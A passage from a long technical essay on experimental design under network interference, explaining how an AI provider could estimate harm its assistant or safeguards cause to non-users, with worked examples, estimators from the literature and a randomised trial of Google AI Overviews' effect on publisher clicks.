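Karwa and Airoldi give a lower bound for a question that lies between the two. Suppose every third party has d linked users, and harm depends only on how many of them are treated, which they call the dose. The question is how much mean harm changes when the dose rises from k − 1 to k.

Their theorem assumes that each third party's users are a random draw from a common pool. Let

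s = √(min(k, d − k) + 1),

which is small when k is near 0 or d and largest when k is near d/2. If the pool has roughly n/s users and d is at most the square root of the pool's size, the best possible mean squared error lies between s/n and s × log(n)/n, apart from constant factors. The lower limit applies to every combination of design and estimator. Near the extremes the error is therefore of order 1/n, and near the middle it is of order √d/n, up to the logarithm. With 100 linked users, √d is 10, while the corresponding factor for τ under separate fair coin flips, 2^d, has 31 digits.

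Intermediate doses are harder to study because no assignment can give every third party the same one. If the provider treats half of all users and each third party is linked to 100, most third parties have between 40 and 60 treated users, and only about 8% have exactly 50. The provider could compare doses of 49 and 50 by treating 49.5% of users, which would put about 8% of third parties at each dose. Treating 1.5% of users would allow a comparison of doses of one and two, with about 34% of third parties at a dose of one and 25% at a dose of two.

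Karwa and Airoldi's design also fixes the total number of treated users in advance. If each user were assigned by a separate coin flip, that total would vary by chance and move everyone's dose up or down together.

Adding up all 100 steps would give τ, but each step needs a trial with a different share of users treated. A provider that could run so many trials could more simply switch the safeguard on for everyone in some periods and off in others.

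### Asking about a smaller change

A provider may only need to know what happens when the share of treated users rises from 10% to 20%, especially if that is its next decision. It could treat 15% of users and reweight each third party by how much more likely their mix of treated and untreated users would be at 20% than at 10%. The estimate is unbiased whatever the shape of the response, but its variance still grows exponentially with the number of users linked to each third party, because the trial's 15% rate differs from both rates being compared.

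Li and Wager (2022), in *Random Graph Asymptotics for Treatment Effect Estimation under Network Interference*, note that estimating harm at an untested treatment rate appears difficult outside very sparse graphs. They focus instead on the slope, the rate at which the mean outcome changes as the treatment probability changes slightly from the tested value. Their unbiased estimator has one part for a person's own treatment and another for the treatments of that person's contacts. Third parties have no treatment of their own, so only the second part applies, and it is identical to ERL with equal link weights. ERL therefore estimates the slope at the tested rate even if harm isn't additive. Multiplying the slope at 15% by 0.1 approximates the change in the mean outcome when the treatment rate rises from 10% to 20%.

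The table shows how many third parties each approach needs for 80% power. In the example, full deployment would reduce harm from 1 in 100 to 0.8 in 100, and each person's risk changes in proportion to exposure.

| Degree | All users against none, fair coin | 20% against 10%, reweighted | 20% against 10%, from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 20 | 37 billion | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
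| 50 | 4 × 10^19 | 8.6 million | 7.5 million |
| 100 | 4 × 10^34 | 26 million | 15 million |
| 1,000 | Over 10^300 | 10^15 | 149 million |

The smaller change needs far fewer people even though its effect is only a tenth as large. But the table leaves out the effect of recipients sharing users, which is large in a dense graph. Suppose each recipient hears from 1,000 of a provider's 10,000 users and the safeguard does nothing. With 15% of users treated by separate coin flips, the slope-based estimate of the 10-point change has a standard error of about 2.8 times the average harm. If slightly more than 15% of users happen to get the safeguard, the average exposure is above its expected value, so ERL's positive weights outweigh its negative ones and the estimate is too high. Measuring more recipients doesn't reduce this error. Li and Wager prove that, in their setting, the estimator's variance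 grows without limit once people in a population of n typically have links to many more than √n others, which is 1,000 contacts in a population of a million.

A small increase in the share of users treated is also a poor guide to full deployment in a pile-on, where a recipient is harmed only if more than half of the users linked to them are untreated. If each recipient is linked to ten users, raising the treated share from 10% to 20% protects about 3.1% of recipients. Full deployment protects all of them, but multiplying the effect of the 10-point increase by ten would predict only 31%.

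### Randomising whole regions or periods

If a provider needs τ itself, it can randomise whole regions, so that all users in a region have the safeguard or none do. When harm stays within regions, precision depends on the number of regions and how much harm varies between them, as it did for towns. The number of users linked to each third party doesn't affect it.

With G regions in each arm, the smallest effect that a trial can detect with 80% power is about

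2.8 × √(2/G) × (standard deviation of regional means),

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. With 20 regions in each arm, this is 0.89 standard deviations. The last column shows the improvement if each region's earlier harm has a correlation of 0.9 with its harm during the trial and the analyst adjusts for it.

| Regions per arm | Detectable effect, in standard deviations | With adjustment for earlier harm |
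|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

If the standard deviation across regions is 20% of the average harm, a trial with 20 regions per arm can detect an 18% fall in harm without adjustment. If it is 50%, the smallest fall the trial can detect is about 44%.

For rare harms, chance adds to the variation between regions. Suppose the safeguard reduces harm from 1 to 0.8 in 10,000, and underlying rates differ between regions with a standard deviation of 20%. Each of the 40 regions would then need about 900,000 recipients, or 36 million in total. If the provider instead randomised each user separately, with each recipient linked to ten users, it would need 3.6 billion recipients.

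Randomising by region works better for some dense harms than for others. People who apply for local jobs mostly compete with others nearby, so a regional trial could measure how AI-written applications affect applicants who don't use an assistant. It would work less well for remote jobs, which attract applicants from everywhere. If a search engine shows every region the same results, generated pages from untreated regions also appear in treated ones, and the trial would find no difference however large the true effect. Harm to trust in messages falls somewhere in between, because people get messages from neighbours and colleagues but also from strangers abroad.

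The provider can instead randomise time periods, in what is called a switchback design. All users have the safeguard in some weeks and none have it in others, so the provider can compare harm with and without the safeguard even if the harm spreads worldwide. A staged rollout also compares periods, but in a fixed order. If harm in one week is independent of harm in the next, 20 weeks in each condition give roughly the same power as 20 regions per arm, with the standard deviation now measured between weeks.

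The main weakness is that effects can carry over from one period to the next. Suppose half of a safeguard's effect appears in the same week and half in the following week. If a separate coin flip decides whether the safeguard is on each week, comparing weeks with and without it recovers only half of τ on average. Switching at most once every four weeks and discarding the first week of each block would recover all of τ, but 40 weeks would then contain only ten coin flips. Lost trust may take months to return, and generated pages can stay online for years, so any practical block length may be too short for these harms. It is easier to use this method to measure a fall in the number of people who find a particular week's scam emails convincing.

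### Displacement in local job markets

In two-stage randomisation, the provider first randomly assigns each region a share of users to treat, then randomly chooses which users in that region to treat. *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* calls this the most commonly analysed design in the literature on interference, and its examples include a French trial by Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013).

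That trial offered job seekers help with finding work. It randomised what share of eligible job seekers in each local area got the offer, and which ones got it. Job seekers with the offer were more likely to find stable work than those in the same area without it. But Crépon and colleagues found that part of this gain came from taking jobs that the others would otherwise have found, so the others' chances fell when more of their competitors had help. An experiment that treated the same share of job seekers in every area could not have shown how much of the gain came from this displacement.

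Invented numbers show how the comparison works. In areas where nobody gets help, 20% of job seekers find stable work. In areas where half get help, 24% of those with help find it and 17% of those without:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| With help against without, in the same areas | +7 points |
| With help against areas where nobody has it | +4 points |
| Without help against areas where nobody has it | −3 points |
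| Everyone in half-treated areas against areas where nobody has help | +0.5 points |

A trial in a single area would show only the first row. Measuring the harm to people without help (the third row) requires areas that differ in the share of users treated.

The provider of an AI assistant could use the same design to measure harm to applicants who aren't its users. If it treated 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of users in different labour markets, comparing the 0% and 100% markets would estimate τ directly, and the other markets would show whether harm rises steadily or has a threshold. If harm is linear in the treated share, a regression of average harm on that share needs twice as many markets to be as precise as a trial that uses only 0% and 100%. Displacement also has to stay within each market, which is less plausible for remote office jobs than for jobs in a local warehouse.

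### Modelling the graph or the market

If a provider can't randomise regions or periods, it can model how links form or how users affect third parties. Li and Wager model the links as random, with a few underlying factors, such as education and experience, determining how likely any two people are to be linked.

This lets the analyst remove the noise that makes the slope-based estimate so variable. In the simplest case, recipients differ only in which users they hear from. The analyst subtracts the average harm from each recipient's harm, so a constant level of harm no longer adds noise when the total number of treated users varies. The estimate then depends only on whether recipients who hear from more treated users than average suffer less harm.

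The subtraction also removes part of the effect. If each recipient hears from a random tenth of all users and every user adds the same amount of harm, about 90% of the slope remains. If each recipient hears from half of all users, half remains. If each hears from every user, none remains, because all recipients have the same number of treated users.

Real networks have communities with different levels of harm, so subtracting one overall average isn't enough. Li and Wager's PC-balancing estimator computes the leading eigenvectors of the table of links, which capture its main patterns, and adjusts the weights so that these patterns can't affect the estimate. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to √ρ, where ρ describes the share of possible links that exist. Other things being equal, a network with 1% of possible links would therefore have about ten times the error of one with 0.01%.

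The proof assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the share of treated contacts, that it doesn't matter which contacts are treated, and that the analyst knows the number of underlying factors. It covers a single network in which the same people are treated and measured, so a provider would need to extend it to third parties. Even then, the result would be the slope at the tested rate, not τ.

Bhattacharya and Sen (2025), in *Causal inference under interference*, instead model the outcomes. Each person's outcome takes one of two values and depends on the person's own treatment and characteristics and on other people's outcomes, with known strengths of interaction. Calculating effects from this model can be extremely slow because n people have 2^n possible combinations of outcomes. Bhattacharya and Sen give evidence that no fast method works for every pattern of interaction, but they find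 one that works for dense graphs, because a small number of blocks can approximate such a graph. Density therefore helps with this calculation, but the answer depends entirely on the model. Their method also uses observational data and assumes that the recorded characteristics account for all confounding.

A market model also uses assumptions in place of some observations. Suppose 60 users and 40 non-users apply for ten interviews, and employers allocate the interviews in proportion to the quality of each applicant's letter. A trial gives an assistant to half of the users and finds that they are twice as likely to get an interview as the other half. In this model, that means the assistant doubles the quality of their letters. If all users had it, each non-user's chance would fall from 10% to 10/160, or 6.25%. The provider has estimated a loss of 3.75 percentage points for non-users without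 observing them under full deployment.

But that result assumes that employers still offer ten interviews. If they respond to better letters by offering 12, the loss is 2.5 points. If they offer 16, non-users lose nothing. The comparison between users with and without the assistant would show the same doubling in all three cases, so the provider couldn't use it to tell which case applied. The provider could find out with a two-stage trial, because employers in some markets would receive letters from many users with the assistant and employers in other markets would receive letters from no such users.

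## When the links are unknown, incomplete or changed by the intervention

The methods described so far need a record of which users can affect which third parties, or at least regions or markets that the harm doesn't spread beyond. A record built from past contact will include some false links and miss some real ones.

### False and missing links

A false link to a user who no longer writes to the recipient makes inverse-probability weighting less precise but doesn't bias it, because that user's treatment doesn't affect the recipient. If harm is additive, ERL with equal link weights is also unbiased, because the false link contributes zero on average.

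Unequal weights remove this protection. Weinstein and Nevo (2023) point out in *Causal inference with misspecified network interference structure* that a correct graph stays correct when links are added, as long as the analyst allows linked users' treatments to combine in any way. This is not guaranteed if the analyst assumes that harm depends only on a summary of those treatments, such as a weighted exposure. ERL recovers 40% of the true effect on average if a recipient's only real sender has a weight of 0.25 and a false link has a weight of 0.75, and 120% if the weights are reversed.

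A missing link biases the estimate even when the weights are equal. Suppose two users each send a recipient two abusive messages a month without the safeguard and none with it, so the effect of full deployment on this recipient is −4 messages a month. The graph contains only one of them. A fair coin decides whether the other user is treated, so that user sends one message a month on average. The recipient gets an average of three messages when the recorded user is untreated and one when that user is treated. The estimate averages −2, half the true effect.

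If harm isn't additive, the loss can be larger or smaller. The table shows the share of the true effect that inverse-probability weighting recovers for a recipient with four senders, each assigned by a fair coin. Harm occurs in the threshold column if at least one sender is untreated, and in the pile-on column if more than half are.

| Senders in the graph | Additive harm | Threshold | Pile-on |
|---|---|---|---|
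| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Missing links shrink estimates, as partial enrolment does. The provider can correct for partial enrolment because it knows the enrolment rate, but it doesn't know what share of links is missing. It also can't assume that the missing senders resemble the recorded ones, because a stranger who first writes during the trial may be more hostile than an old acquaintance.

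A provider can partly check for missing links by comparing ERL estimates from a narrow graph and a wider one. For example, it could link users to everyone they messaged in the last 90 days, then to everyone they messaged in the last two years. If harm is additive and the extra links are all false, the two estimates have the same average. A difference too large to be chance would mean that the narrow graph leaves out links through which the intervention affects harm. The check can't detect links missing from both graphs.

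### What an estimate from a wrong graph measures

*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (Sävje, 2021) defines an effect that an analyst can estimate even when the recorded exposure is incomplete. For each person, it is the difference in expected outcome between two recorded exposures, with each expected outcome averaged over the random assignments that produce that exposure. In the example with one recorded sender and one unrecorded sender, it is the effect of treating the recorded sender while a coin flip decides the other's treatment, which is −2.

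Sävje proves that the usual weighted estimators converge to this quantity as the experiment grows, even if individual errors are large, provided that different people's errors are only weakly related. An error here is the difference between a person's actual outcome and the outcome expected from their recorded exposure. If each recipient has a different unrecorded sender, the errors tend to average out. If one unrecorded account writes to everyone on the list, its random assignment affects everyone's harm at once, so the errors don't average out even when the list is longer. Researchers generally can't tell from the data whether the errors are weakly related.

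The result is reassuring for researchers who want to know the effect of the recorded exposure, but less so for a provider that wants τ. A large trial with half the links missing could give a very narrow confidence interval around half the true effect.

Weinstein and Nevo derive limits on the bias from using the wrong graph. The largest possible bias depends on how much the probability of each exposure differs between the assumed graph and the true one. One of their examples is the anti-bullying experiment in US schools, which asked students to name up to ten friends. Links would be missing for any student who had more than ten friends or forgot to name one.

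If researchers have several candidate graphs, Weinstein and Nevo offer an estimator that is unbiased as long as one of them is correct. Its variance increases with the number of graphs and how much they differ. For τ, a provider could get similar protection by combining the graphs, keeping every link that appears in any of them. Suppose one graph comes from emails and another from social media, each links a recipient to three users, and one user appears in both. The combined graph links the recipient to five users. If a fair coin decides whether each user is treated, the chance that all five are treated is 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 8 for the three users in either original graph. The combined graph is valid as long as every sender appears in at least one of the original graphs.

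Researchers with only one graph can instead test how sensitive their result is to errors in it. In Weinstein and Nevo's method, the analyst first assumes a pattern of errors, such as a 5% chance that any recorded link is false and an average of one missing sender per recipient. The analyst then draws many possible true graphs under that assumption and calculates the effect for each. The recorded graph is a weak basis for a decision if the estimates vary widely, and even when they agree, the conclusion depends on the assumed pattern of errors.

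*Identification and Estimation of Heterogeneous Interference Effects under Unknown Network* (Zhang, Onnela and colleagues, 2025) uses an observed network to learn about an unobserved one, assuming that the two have the same communities but not necessarily the same links. The paper applies its method to stroke patients in California, where the availability of a clot-removal procedure at one hospital can affect patients who first arrive at another. Recorded transfers between hospitals happen for many reasons, so they don't show exactly which hospitals affect each other. The method finds communities of hospitals in the transfer records, then estimates how strongly treatment in one community affects outcomes in another.

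The method can separate these effects only if they differ in size between communities. It also assumes a linear equation with independent, normally distributed errors, so its conclusions depend on more than the randomisation. A provider that knew which users work together could try something similar, but harassment would have to follow the same community divisions as work.

Even without a graph, an analyst may be able to show that a safeguard prevented some harm. Bhadra and Schweinberger describe a method by Choi that assumes treatment can move each person's outcome in only one direction. For a safeguard, this means that nobody suffers more harm under any assignment than they would if no user had it. The method then gives a conservative lower limit on the harm the safeguard prevented during the trial. The harm prevented during the trial differs from τ because only some users had the safeguard.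 The assumption fails if a user whose message is blocked turns to a different victim.

### When the intervention creates new contacts

An assistant that drafts a good opening message may lead users to write to strangers they would not otherwise have contacted. A graph recorded before the trial misses these new contacts, while one recorded during the trial includes them but has links that depend on the treatment.

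Wang and colleagues show that this dependence can cause bias even if the total number of links stays the same. Suppose a user writes to Anna if treated and to Ben if not. The user's messages do no harm, so the true effect is zero, but Anna gets nine abusive messages a month from other people and Ben gets two. If links are recorded during the trial, Anna counts as fully treated whenever she has a link, and Ben counts as untreated whenever he has one. If a fair coin decides whether the user is treated, inverse-probability weighting gives an average estimate of (9 − 2)/2 = 3.5, because the treatment determines which recipient enters the comparison.

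Wang and colleagues propose two tests for whether treatment changes the links. The simpler one compares how many links treated and untreated users have gained or lost since before the trial. The second counts the treated users linked to each third party. If treatment doesn't affect links, these counts should vary as they would if treatments were assigned by coin flip after the links had formed. The analyst can simulate this variation by redrawing the treatments many times on the observed graph. The second test can miss some changes, for example if a link to one user forms only when a different user is treated.

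Their solution uses "anchor" links, which would exist whatever treatment anyone received. In its simplest form, the model for third party i is

Y_i = α_i + b_i × (number of treated users linked to i),

where the links are those that exist during the trial, α_i is i's harm when no user is treated, and b_i is the change caused by each treated user. If L_i users would be linked to i under full deployment, the effect on i is b_i × L_i. The analyst estimates the two factors separately:

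1. To estimate b_i, the analyst uses only the coin flips of i's anchor users. If i has k_i of them, the estimate is Y_i Σ_j (z_j − p) / (k_i p(1 − p)), where the sum covers those users only.
2. To estimate L_i, the analyst starts with k_i, counts the treated users whose links to i are not anchors, and divides that count by p. With a fair coin, each such user counts twice, because on average half of the users who would write under full deployment are untreated during the trial.
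3. The analyst multiplies the two estimates for each third party and averages the products.

For example, suppose a recipient gets three abusive messages a month if nobody has the assistant, and each treated user linked to them adds two. Two acquaintances would stay in touch regardless, and two strangers would write only if they had the assistant. Full deployment raises the number of messages from 3 to 11, so the true effect is 8. With a fair coin, the methods give these averages:

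| Method | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| ERL, links from before the trial | 4 |
| ERL, links observed during the trial | 20 |
| Anchor links | 8 |

ERL with links from before the trial leaves out the strangers. With links observed during the trial, ERL includes the strangers only when they are treated, so it never subtracts anything for them. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 2,000 outcome units and 400 treatment units. Links observed during the trial could lead to severe overestimation, while links from before the trial led to much smaller underestimation. The anchor estimates were centred on the true effect but varied more.

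Wang and colleagues suggest finding anchors by using earlier data to predict which links are unlikely to disappear. On Facebook, fewer than 0.5% of group memberships disappear over two weeks, while one recent test created new memberships at a rate of 0.75%. When some supposed anchors disappeared in their simulations, the bias stayed small compared with the effect. For messages, suitable anchors might be links between relatives or colleagues who have written to each other every week for a year.

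The method makes strong assumptions. A user's own treatment must be the only one that affects whether that user writes to a recipient, which rules out users recruiting one another. Every recipient must have at least one anchor, which excludes people who had never heard from any user before the trial. Unless the analyst sets different weights in advance, the model also assumes that acquaintances and new strangers affect a recipient equally, though a crude message from a stranger may be much more frightening than one from a colleague.

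The model is also unsuitable for a safeguard that works by making users stop writing. It counts only treated users who still have a link, so an abusive user who stops when treated has the same effect in the equation as an untreated user who continues. Links from before the trial are better here because they show who could have written, so a drop to zero messages counts as a reduction in harm.

Wang and colleagues have no consistent estimator of the variance, so they substitute the variance of a simpler estimator that ignores new links. The resulting confidence intervals contained the true effect too rarely when treatment created many links. The intervals are therefore least reliable for an intervention that greatly increases contact with strangers.

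### Staged rollouts

A provider can do without the graph if it also measures harm before the trial. Yu, Airoldi and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure*, develop this idea for additive harm. Let h(p) be mean harm when a random share p of users is treated. Treating 10% of users then produces a tenth of the full effect on average, so

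τ = [h(p) − h(0)] / p.

If mean harm falls from 5 to 4.75 when 10% of users are treated, the estimate is −0.25 / 0.1 = −2.5. The estimate uses only two averages, so it doesn't matter who is linked to whom or how many links there are. The method also works when every third party is linked to every user, because harm without the safeguard is measured before the trial.

Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, extend the method to harm that isn't additive. They assume that the treatments of at most β users can combine to produce an additional effect, the same assumption that used the letter k in the discussion of ERL. For two linked users, harm has the form

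a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + cz₁z₂,

where c is the additional effect of treating both. Each user is treated with probability p and both are with probability p², so expected harm is a + (b₁ + b₂)p + cp². In general, mean harm is a polynomial of degree β in the treated share. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) calls this the key insight behind a class of estimators that need no graph.

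The values at β + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree β, so the provider measures harm before the trial and at β further stages. It can give each user a random number between 0 and 1 and, at each stage, treat everyone whose number is below the share for that stage. More users then join at each stage and nobody loses the treatment.

With β = 2 and shares of 0, 25% and 50%, the curve through the three means implies

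τ = 2h(0) − 8h(0.25) + 6h(0.5).

A large trial might consist of many copies of the earlier example with four users, where the safeguard reduces mean harm from 5 to 2.5. If B's harm is 4 and C's is 5.5 when only one of their two users is treated, mean harm is 5 − 3p + 0.5p², or 5, 4.28125 and 3.625 at the three stages. The formula gives the correct effect, 10 − 34.25 + 21.75 = −2.5, although no stage treated more than half of the users. The additive formula uses only the first and last means and gives −2.75.

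The cost is that small errors in the means become large errors in τ. If the three means have independent errors of the same size, the error in τ is √(2² + 8² + 6²), or about 10, times as large. The table gives this multiplier for equally spaced stages:

| Users whose treatments can combine (β) | Up to 50% of users treated | Up to 10% treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 441 |
| 3 | 62 | 17,000 |

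Cortez and colleagues give LinkedIn as an example of a company that might treat 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days. Five stages would in principle be enough for β = 5, but estimates from such small shares of users would be useless. Cortez and colleagues recommend choosing a low β when the true value is unknown, which adds some bias but reduces noise.

That bias can be severe. Suppose each recipient has ten senders and a single untreated sender is enough to cause harm. With half the users treated, only one recipient in 1,024 is safe. The formula for β = 2 gives an effect of about −0.006, even though full deployment would protect everyone.

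For rare harms, the case for a staged rollout also depends on β. Suppose the safeguard would reduce harm from 1 to 0.8 in 10,000, with each treated user contributing equally to the reduction. Suppose also that whether a third party suffers harm at one stage is independent of whether they do at another. With the additive formula and half the users treated, the provider would need to measure about 15 million third parties at each stage for 80% power. ERL would need 71 million if each third party had ten linked users. But the staged rollout would need about 190 million if the provider allowed for β = 2.

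### Changes over time

All of these calculations assume that mean harm would have stayed the same if nobody had been treated. Randomising which users are treated first doesn't control what else happens during each stage. Abuse may rise during an election campaign or fall over the summer holidays, and the formula can't separate such changes from the effects of the safeguard.

In the example with a true effect of −2.5, changes as small as 2% of the original level of harm have a visible effect on the estimate:

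| Unrelated change in mean harm | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | −2.5 |
| Rises by 0.1 at each stage | −2.1 |
| 0.1 higher at the 25% stage only | −3.3 |
| 0.1 higher at the 50% stage only | −1.9 |

A steady rise of 0.625 per stage would hide the effect completely. Measuring more people wouldn't help, because everyone's harm changes together. But a difference in how the provider measures harm cancels out if it is the same at every stage, because the three multipliers add up to zero.

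Cortez and colleagues assume that effects don't change over time, but suggest a correction for outside trends. If the provider treats only a small share of users, many people remain unaffected, and the analyst can estimate the trend from changes in their outcomes. This correction is hard to apply to third parties because, without a graph, the analyst doesn't know which of them are unaffected.

A provider could use recipients in a country where the assistant isn't available as a comparison group, if harm there normally follows the same trend. It could also start the rollout at randomly chosen times in different regions, which again requires harm to stay mostly within regions. If the safeguard is easy to switch off, the provider could run the 0%, 25% and 50% stages several times in random order, as in a switchback design. Outside changes would add noise but no systematic bias, and the provider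 wouldn't have to treat more than half of its users. Effects that carry over into the next stage would still distort the result.

### Tracing incidents to users

The provider may not know whom each user could harm, but it may be able to find out who caused a particular incident. If a recipient reports a threat, for instance, the message may identify the account that sent it. When harm is additive and every incident belongs to exactly one user, the provider can estimate τ by comparing the users themselves:

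τ̂ = (m/n) × (mean traced harm per treated user − mean traced harm per untreated user).

This is the user-side calculation that Tan and colleagues use, except that the provider doesn't need a list of possible links. The difference between treated and untreated users estimates the average effect per user, and multiplying it by m/n gives the corresponding effect per third party.

Suppose 10,000 users can reach 30,000 recipients, and half of the users get the safeguard. The provider traces 1,000 threats to treated users and 2,000 to untreated ones, or 0.2 and 0.4 per user. The estimated effect is (10,000/30,000) × (−0.2), or about −0.067 threats per recipient. If the provider didn't know the number of recipients, it could still estimate that full deployment would prevent 2,000 threats.

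Tracing also makes better use of the data because it counts every incident, including those suffered by people with both treated and untreated senders. If each incident comes from a different user, tracing would need about 7 million third parties to detect a fall from 1 to 0.8 victims in 10,000, however many users each third party is linked to. Inverse-probability weighting would need 28 million if everyone had three linked users. If a few users cause most of the incidents, tracing becomes less precise too, but the ordinary standard error for comparing users accounts for this.

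Displacement can make the estimate far too high. Suppose 1,000 users would each send one threat, and the provider gives half of them a safeguard that stops all threats from their accounts. The provider traces 500 threats to untreated users and none to treated ones, so it estimates that full deployment would prevent 1,000. But if 40% of blocked users send the threat from an ordinary email account instead, full deployment would prevent only 600.

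The error is different if blocked users ask a friend to send the threat using the same assistant. Suppose each of the 1,000 has one such friend, who would otherwise send no threats. Half of the 500 blocked users have an untreated friend, so 250 threats move to accounts without the safeguard. The provider traces 750 threats to untreated users and estimates that full deployment would prevent 1,500. The true number is 1,000, because under full deployment the friends' accounts would have the safeguard too.

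Tan and colleagues allow for some influence between users by measuring indirect exposure, the number of other treated users linked to each of a user's third parties. Calculating this number requires the graph, and the count leaves out a friend who had no earlier link to the victim.

When several users cause an incident together, there may be no correct way to assign it to one of them. The table shows what happens if the provider assigns each incident to one untreated sender, chosen at random when there is more than one. Each sender has a 50% chance of being treated, and in every case full deployment would prevent one incident per recipient.

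| Number of senders | One untreated sender is enough | All senders must be untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −2.0 | −0.002 |

If one untreated sender is enough to cause an incident, the estimate of harm prevented by the safeguard includes harm that another sender would have caused anyway. If an incident requires all the senders to be untreated, most incidents are prevented during the trial, so far fewer are observed than would occur without the safeguard.

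Untraceable incidents cause the same problem as unreported ones. If the provider traces the same share of incidents in both groups and knows that share, it can correct the estimate. But if the safeguard makes incidents easier to trace, for example by adding a label to every message, the number of traced incidents can rise even when harm falls.

Tracing therefore works best for harm that consists of separate events, each with a clear source, such as a fraudulent payment or a visit that a publisher loses, as in the search-summary experiment described in the next section. It can't measure how afraid someone is after months of messages from many people, or how much less people trust email in general.

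### Learning the links after the assignment

A provider might plan to randomise users now and collect information about links later. Karwa and Airoldi calculate how much worse this delay can make the estimate when the population consists of separate groups and people affect only others in their own group. In their setting, the people treated are also the people measured. They compare an experimenter who knows the groups before assigning treatment with one who learns them only in time for the analysis. Neither experimenter assumes a particular relationship between harm and the number of treated people in a group.

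If there are G groups and the experimenter knows them in advance, one coin flip per group is enough. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the worst-case mean squared error of the best method is then between 1/G and 4/G, whatever the size of the groups. If the experimenter doesn't know the groups when assigning treatment and each has s members, the error is at least

(1/8) × min(1, 2^s/G).

The difficulty arises because estimating τ requires some groups in which everyone is treated and others in which nobody is. If the experimenter doesn't know the groups, at least one of these two patterns has a chance of no more than 1 in 2^s in any particular group, however many people are treated. Karwa and Airoldi also prove that using other information, such as people's ages, doesn't reduce the worst-case error if the experimenter knows nothing about how that information relates to the groups.

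The table converts these limits into typical errors for 100,000 groups:

| People per group | Groups known before assignment: at most | Groups learned afterwards: at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.036 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

If a trial of two million people in groups of 20 ignores the groups when assigning treatment, it could do no better, up to a constant factor, than flipping one coin to treat everyone or nobody. Complete information about the groups at the analysis stage doesn't fix this, because the assignment didn't produce the outcomes needed to estimate τ.

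Learning the groups late increases the error much less when estimating the effect of a person's own treatment. For the effect when nobody else in the group is treated, the best achievable error is of order 1/G whether or not the groups are known in advance, because treating a small share of people often leaves a group with one treated member or none. For the effect when about half of the others are treated, learning the groups late multiplies the mean squared error by roughly √s at most. For groups of 20, √s is about 4.5, while 2^s is about a million.

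A provider that expects harm to stay within schools or workplaces should find out which users belong to each school or workplace before it assigns the safeguard. If it can't, it will have to rely on an assumption, such as that harm is additive.

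## What experiments with deployed AI systems have measured

Several randomised trials of AI systems in real use have reported outcomes for people other than the users. None was designed to estimate τ, but their results are still relevant to it. How relevant they are depends on whom the researchers randomised, how many users could affect each outsider, and how closely the reported comparison matches full deployment versus no deployment.

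### AI summaries in Google Search

Google often places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on its search results page. The summary draws on other websites. A user who finds the answer in it has less reason to visit those sites, and their publishers lose visitors when users decide not to click.

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who searched with Google on desktop computers and agreed to install a browser extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In the first two groups, more than 95% either noticed no change or weren't sure.

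The main outcome was organic clicks, which are clicks through to outside websites other than advertisements:

| | With AI Overviews | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search that triggers an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Clicks per search that doesn't | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Share of Overview searches with no click | 72% | 54% |

The first row shows a fall of 38%. Agarwal and Sen put it at 39.8% in a later account of the trial. The small difference in the second row is consistent with chance, as expected, because the extension did not change those pages.

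The 39.8% figure overstates the loss in publishers' total traffic because only about 42% of searches triggered an Overview. Across all searches, clicks per search were 19% lower with Overviews. The loss in total clicks per person over the two weeks was smaller, about 15%, because people without Overviews happened to search slightly less.

The graph linking users to publishers is probably very dense. People in the trial had visited about 200 different websites each in the 20 days before it began, and a popular publisher may have millions of readers. Removing Overviews for 374 people did not noticeably change any publisher's exposure, so a publisher's own traffic records could not have revealed the effect. But each click belongs to one user, so Agarwal and Sen could measure the loss by counting users' clicks. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those without Overviews made 7.6 more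 clicks each on searches that would have triggered one, with a standard error of 2.0. If a million similar users visited 50,000 publishers between them, each publisher would lose an average of about 150 visits a fortnight to Overviews.

This calculation comes close to τ for clicks, but it relies on several assumptions. One is that the participants resemble other users. They were paid volunteers from the research platform Prolific, and the trial didn't cover searches on phones. Another is that one person's clicks don't affect what other people see, which would be false if Google used clicks to rank pages.

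The calculation also assumes that publishers would produce the same material with or without Overviews. This was true in the trial because 374 people were too few for any publisher to react to. If a publisher loses 15% of its search traffic for years, it may cut staff, put articles behind a paywall or close, and then even users without Overviews would have less to click on. The trial therefore estimates the immediate loss of traffic under full deployment, and the long-run loss could be larger.

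An average over publishers also hides large differences. Nearly all of the effect came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page. On those searches, the first organic result averaged 0.12 clicks with the Overview, about half as many as the 0.23 without it. Results further down lost fewer clicks because they had few to lose. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long visitors stayed or how quickly they left, although Google has argued that visitors who still click through are more valuable. Links inside the Overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks.

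People sent to AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search. Many of them uninstalled the extension or bypassed it, so those who remained were no longer a random group. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat this result as exploratory.

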